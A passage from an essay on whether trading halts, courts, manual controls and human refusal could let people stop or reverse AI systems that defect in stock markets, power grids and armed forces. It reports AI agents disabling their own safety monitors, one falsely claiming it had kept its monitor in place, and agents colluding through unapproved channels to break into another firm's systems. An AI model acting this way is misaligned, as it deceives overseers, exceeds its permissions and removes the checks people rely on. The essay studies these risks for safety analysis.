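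People outside a firm also have the authority to stop its trading. The SEC, for example, can suspend trading without the consent of any firm or its software. Officials also don't need to understand what has gone wrong. The London Metal Exchange's chief executive cancelled the nickel trades without knowing why the price had risen. This partly answers Christiano's argument about immune systems, because stopping everything requires far less understanding than identifying the program responsible. But someone still has to recognise that the market is in trouble, and quiet theft might go unnoticed for a long time.

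The law offers further protection because share ownership doesn't rest on computer records alone. If an AI system altered a depository's records to move shares to a new account, the main evidence of who owned them would change, but a court could still order their return. Recovering The DAO's ether, by contrast, depended on agreement among the network's users. To recover shares through a court, brokers and investors would need evidence that the AI system couldn't alter, such as statements stored offline.

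People can also tolerate a closed stock market for some time, as they did for more than four months in 1914. Officials are therefore more willing to order a closure than they would be if it endangered lives. A closure would still hurt pensioners and companies that needed cash, and the pressure to reopen would grow every week.

Finally, rival firms have reasons to catch one another's programs misbehaving. A bank that loses money to a competitor's agent will want to know why, and it has its own records of the trades. Karnofsky's reply about the balance of power applies here, since rivalry between owners doesn't guarantee rivalry between their AI systems. Dou and colleagues' learning programs, for example, cooperated even though they worked for competing traders. But that cooperation made their owners richer, and firms would have much more reason to look for cooperation that cost them all money.

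Most of these features help people stop trading. Good records and rival firms could also help them reopen the market, but both would offer less protection if firms used the same AI suppliers.

### Evidence from AI agents in 2026

The case that the safeguards would hold is weaker if AI systems already interfere with the controls on them, and in 2026 some did. In October OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve these safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told the user that it had left its monitor in place. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI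 says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for this behavior, but suggested that it might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task. The agents were writing code, not trading. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted to harm the company, but a missing control is equally dangerous whether an agent removed it out of ambition or carelessness.

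Small lapses by an AI model could leave weaknesses at many firms, even if no system planned them. As an invented example, suppose banks use one model for a million maintenance jobs a year, and it removes a control without permission in one job out of 10,000. That makes 100 missing controls a year. If staff find them only at an annual review, each goes unnoticed for six months on average, so about 50 are missing at any given time. A defecting system or a human attacker would find these weaknesses. Automatic daily checks would leave almost no controls missing at any given time.

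OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, agents meant to work separately collaborated through unapproved channels and broke into another company's systems, after which people stopped the runs. This is the closest known event to a coordinated defection, since the agents acted together against their operator's restrictions. But most were trying to succeed at tests they had been given, not to take power, and they all belonged to one company. The incident undermines the assumption that agents can't cooperate unless people connect them, though it doesn't show that agents from rival companies would cooperate.

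People did stop these agents, which is what reversal power requires. This was easy for OpenAI because it was only running tests and nobody depended on the agents' work. Christiano said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that once people have delegated most work to AI, they may have no other way to get it done, and the AI may be able to stop them from taking it back. Stock markets already have part of the first problem, because nobody could clear a normal day's trades by hand, but there is no sign yet of the second.

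### Power grids and armed forces

Power grids also have few gateways, since a small number of control rooms manage a large area, and governments have authority over the companies that run them. But shutting down a grid causes a blackout, which soon threatens hospitals and water supplies. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so operators can't pause the system while they investigate. They also can't cancel electricity that customers have already used, and restarting a grid that has shut down completely can take days because many power stations need electricity to start.

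Grids have one advantage over markets in that people can operate some of the equipment by hand. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, utility staff restored it within hours by going to the substations and switching the equipment back on. This is possible only as long as companies keep enough trained staff and equipment with manual controls.

Armed forces have even fewer of the market's advantages. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war" in which automated weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators had given stock markets circuit breakers but that battlefields had nothing similar. An exchange can halt all buyers and sellers at once, but neither side in a war can make the other stop,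 and a side that pauses its own weapons may leave itself open to attack.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that armed forces adopt their own circuit breakers for AI. These could prevent one country's systems from escalating by mistake. They could work well in peacetime, but commanders would be under pressure to switch them off during a war. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that rivals may copy one another's speed even if they are uncomfortable with it, as high-frequency traders have done. Competition between armies gives each side a reason to remove human checks, whereas competition between trading firms can help expose a faulty program.

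The other advantages don't carry over well either. Courts can't reverse deaths the way they can return stolen shares. Outside authority often ultimately depends on armed force, so if the armed forces themselves defect, as in Chile, there may be nobody to enforce an order.

Most armed forces still have people at many levels who can refuse to act, and this has mattered before. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the alarm because the system was new and a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. He checked with the crews of separate ground radars, who saw nothing, and reported a malfunction. If one AI system had run both the satellites and the radars, the radars might have confirmed the false alarm. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites the incident,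 alongside the flash crash, as an example of how fast automated systems can turn a hidden fault into a disaster.
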